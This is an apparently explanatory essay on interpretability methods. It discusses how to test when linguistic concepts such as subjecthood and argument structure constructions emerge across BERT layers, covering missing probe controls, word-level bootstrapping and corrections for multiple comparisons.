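Suppose a probe for "is the subject" scores 82% at layer 2 on held-out nouns, and still scores 81% when the words are shuffled and each noun keeps the label it had in the original sentence. The first result rules out a memorized list of nouns, and the second shows that most of the score does not depend on word order. The probe may be using the tendency of nouns like "chef" to be subjects, or information that attention has copied from other words in the sentence.

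The next step is to test the same noun in both roles. If the probe labels "chef" a subject in both, its result is no evidence that layer 2 encodes subjecthood. If it gets both right, the layer carries information about the role that the averages had hidden.

The controls disagreed for Scivetti and Schneider's probes for "day to day". The probes did well on new nouns even with ten training examples per class, so they are unlikely to have memorized a list. But the probes on the first three layers often accepted reordered phrases. Those layers mostly provide type-level information about the nouns.

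### Beating the untrained network but not layer 0

Suppose a probe for "names an animal" scores 88% at both layer 0 and layer 3 of the trained model, but 70% at layer 3 of a fully random network. Training has put the concept into the embedding table, and the next three layers have preserved it. A threshold rule would place the concept's emergence at layer 0. If the control network instead kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the blocks, a lower score at layer 3 would show only that random blocks degrade the information in the embeddings.

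A conditional probe that reads both layers should confirm that layer 3 adds nothing, but a gain that is not statistically significant may still not be zero. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a study of which solutions language models choose by default, uses an equivalence test for claims of no difference. To apply that test here, the researcher would first choose the smallest gain that matters, such as 2 points. The layers would then count as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the gain lay entirely between −2 and 2 points.

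*'Layer su Layer'* (Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini, 2026) found a related conflict in four BERT-style models. Its probes distinguished the Italian counterpart of "day to day" from lookalikes with high accuracy, while accuracy on a control task stayed near chance. But a probe on the nouns' fastText vectors also did well, and the probes on the BERT-style models outperformed it only in the middle to late layers.

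The baseline mattered even more when the probes had to distinguish the construction's meanings. One meaning requires a plural noun, so fastText vectors for the inflected nouns did much better than vectors for their dictionary forms. The models beat this stronger baseline only in their highest layers. However, fastText may contain type-level information that the models' own layer 0 embeddings lack, so a layer that falls short of fastText could still improve on layer 0.

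Gorzoni and colleagues let a noun appear in both the training and test sets if its label differed between them. A probe that memorized the noun's training label would be wrong on the test sentence. This makes the test more demanding, but it may also lower the scores for early layers and make the construction seem to emerge in a later layer.

The researchers also tested the probes on two prepositions that were not in the training data. When the probe read the vector at the preposition, accuracy was close to the baseline in the lowest layers and rose sharply between layers 4 and 8. When they replaced the preposition with BERT's marker for an unknown word, accuracy started higher and rose steadily to nearly 90%. The preposition's identity therefore seems to have caused errors in the probes of early layers. However, all 100 test phrases had the same meaning, so a probe biased towards that label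 would also have scored well.

### A jump from 25% to 90% in one layer

In February 2026, Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, reported a much earlier emergence layer. Argument structure constructions are sentence patterns that link a verb to its participants. The study covers four of them:

| Construction | Example | What the corpus search looked for |
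|---|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red | A verb, a noun or pronoun, and an adjective |
| Caused-motion | He pushed the cart into the garage | A verb, a noun, and a preposition or adverb phrase |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book | A verb, a pronoun or noun, and another noun |
| Way | He fought his way to the top | A verb, a possessive, and "way" |

Liu and Wu took 200 sentences per construction from fiction, half from a British corpus and half from an American one, and checked them all by hand. They trained a linear classifier for each layer of BERT-base and each type of token, using five-fold cross-validation. At layer 1, all the classifiers scored near the 25% expected from guessing. From layer 2 onward, they all scored above 90%, including those for subjects, determiners and the marker that BERT adds at the start of each text.

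The study controls for genre, balances the four classes and tests each probe on new sentences. It reports none of the five controls in the table above.

The score at layer 1 is harder to explain than the one at layer 2, because BERT's early layers identify words well. If the object probe reads "way" in every Way sentence, recognizing that one word and guessing the rest would give

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 1/3 = 50%

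"Layer 1" in the results may be the embedding output. The start marker has the same vector there in every sentence, so a probe trained on it could do no better than guessing. That would not explain the low scores for verbs and objects, so the layer numbering and the vector extraction both need checking.

In *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025) had found the same jump on 2,000 sentences written by GPT-4, with transitive sentences in place of the Way construction, so the jump is not limited to one dataset. But both studies used the same model and similar methods, so a numbering error could affect both.

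The determiner result at layer 2 is good evidence that attention has brought in information from elsewhere in the sentence, since "the" does not identify a construction, though a possessive such as "his" might if the probe counts it as a determiner. But attention may have brought in only the identity of individual words that indicate the construction. In the word counts that Ramezani and colleagues report, caused-motion sentences have three determiners and a preposition for every verb, resultatives have two and a preposition, transitives have two and no preposition, and ditransitives have one and no preposition. Counting these words would identify all four constructions. Liu and Wu's natural sentences vary more, but their search patterns also tie each construction to particular kinds of words.

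Each missing control would test a different explanation:

| Missing control | Possible version | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Give each verb a random construction label | Whether a probe can memorize verbs, even from the vector at a determiner |
| Held-out words | Keep all sentences with the same verb or object on one side of the split | Whether the result extends to new verbs and objects |
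| Untrained network | Run the probes on randomized copies of BERT | Whether the jump needs learned attention or only some mixing of words |
| Shuffled text | Shuffle the words of the test sentences | Whether the probes need word order |
| Layer 0 | Probe the average of all layer-0 vectors in a sentence | How far vocabulary alone gets the probe |

The word "way" cannot be held out, because every Way sentence contains it. A held-out split would have to drop that construction, which would raise the score expected from guessing to 33%. For the other three, *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar* describes a precedent, a 2022 experiment by Li, Zhu and colleagues on ditransitives, resultatives, caused-motion sentences and a removal construction. Their test sentences had no words in common, yet models trained on more data increasingly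 grouped them by construction. This shows that models can represent such patterns without shared vocabulary, but not that they do so at layer 2.

Liu and Wu's result could pass all of these tests. Words such as "way" and "into" are part of the constructions, so a probe that uses them is not making a mistake. The claim that BERT represents an abstract pattern needs more evidence, such as a test on sentences that keep the words but change the construction. "She painted the red wall" has the same words as "She painted the wall red" but is not a resultative. The probe would need a fifth label for such sentences, since it now has to choose one of the four constructions.

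The choice of extra sentences would matter too. When Gorzoni and colleagues trained probes with only superficial lookalikes as negative examples, the probes more often misclassified other constructions as the one under study.

Liu and Wu's own clustering measure points to a later layer than the probe does. The start-marker vectors for different constructions overlap heavily in layers 1 and 2 and separate best at layer 4. This is compatible with the probe result, because a probe can pick out a few informative directions, while the clustering measure depends on distances across all directions.

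### Is a difference between two layers real?

With 800 sentences, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1 point, so sampling error cannot explain a jump of 65 points. Most claims about layers rest on much smaller differences. A bootstrap estimates their uncertainty by repeating the comparison on random resamples of the test data:

1. Draw as many words as the test set contains, with replacement, and include all sentences for each word drawn.
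2. Score both layers on this sample and subtract one accuracy from the other.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval.

Drawing words instead of sentences matters because errors on the same word tend to go together. If each word has m sentences and ρ is the correlation between errors on two sentences with the same word, then

standard error with words as the unit / standard error with sentences as the unit ≈ √(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

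With 20 sentences per noun, the ratio is 2.2 when ρ is 0.2 and 4.5 when ρ is 1, as it is for a layer-0 probe.

The effect is often smaller in other kinds of data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research ideas, tested both approaches on 200 groups of six comparisons. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11 to 27% but left the ranking unchanged.

Step 2 scores both layers on the same words. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) follows this principle by resampling groups of vocabulary and keeping all paired conditions within each group.

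A bootstrap also needs enough distinct words. *Many Solutions, One Answer* treats three groups of related problems as too few. If "give" and "tell" made up most of the ditransitive sentences, 200 sentences would provide little evidence about other verbs.

The bootstrap keeps the trained probe fixed, so it misses the variation from the choice of training words. Retraining and testing the probe on new random splits of the vocabulary captures that variation. Gorzoni and colleagues average over five such splits. Changing only the random seed of a logistic regression probe is not enough, because its starting weights barely affect the result. The splits share much of their training data, so dividing the standard deviation across splits by √5 would make the average look too precise. None of these methods shows whether retraining the language model would give the same layer.

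Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same data inflates that score. If all 13 layers of BERT-base, including layer 0, had a true accuracy of 80% and independent standard errors of 1 point, the best would score about 81.7% on average. Errors at different layers are usually correlated, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

When a threshold is used to decide where a concept emerges, noise can similarly make the concept seem to emerge earlier than it does. If the true accuracy is 69% at each of layers 0 to 4, the same random errors give a 58% chance that the measured accuracy passes 70% in at least one of those layers.

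*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a study of words that became more common after language models spread, warns that 95% intervals lose their usual coverage when they are computed on the same data used to select the words. For one result, it selects words using half of the journals and computes the interval on the other half. A probing study can similarly divide its vocabulary into three parts: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer and one to compute the final score.

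Testing many layers also creates false positives. Thirteen layers make 78 pairs, and if all the layers were equally good, about four pairs would still differ at the 5% level by chance. *The Dead Salmons* shows this with a random BERT and 300 film-review sentences. Without a correction for multiple testing, some of the many components tested across the model's layers correlate "significantly" with sentiment.

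Comparing each of BERT-base's 12 upper layers with layer 0 takes 12 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval should therefore run from the 0.21st to the 99.79th percentile of the bootstrap differences. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles* uses these limits for its own 12 comparisons, with 10,000 resamples. With only 1,000, about two values would lie beyond each limit, too few to place it reliably.

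*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applies the Holm correction to another set of 12 tests. This method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does and misses fewer real differences.

To test whether a control changes the emergence layer, a researcher can apply the same rule to the curves with and without the control in each resample and record the difference between the two layers. If the 95% interval for that difference includes zero, the researcher cannot conclude that the control changed the layer.
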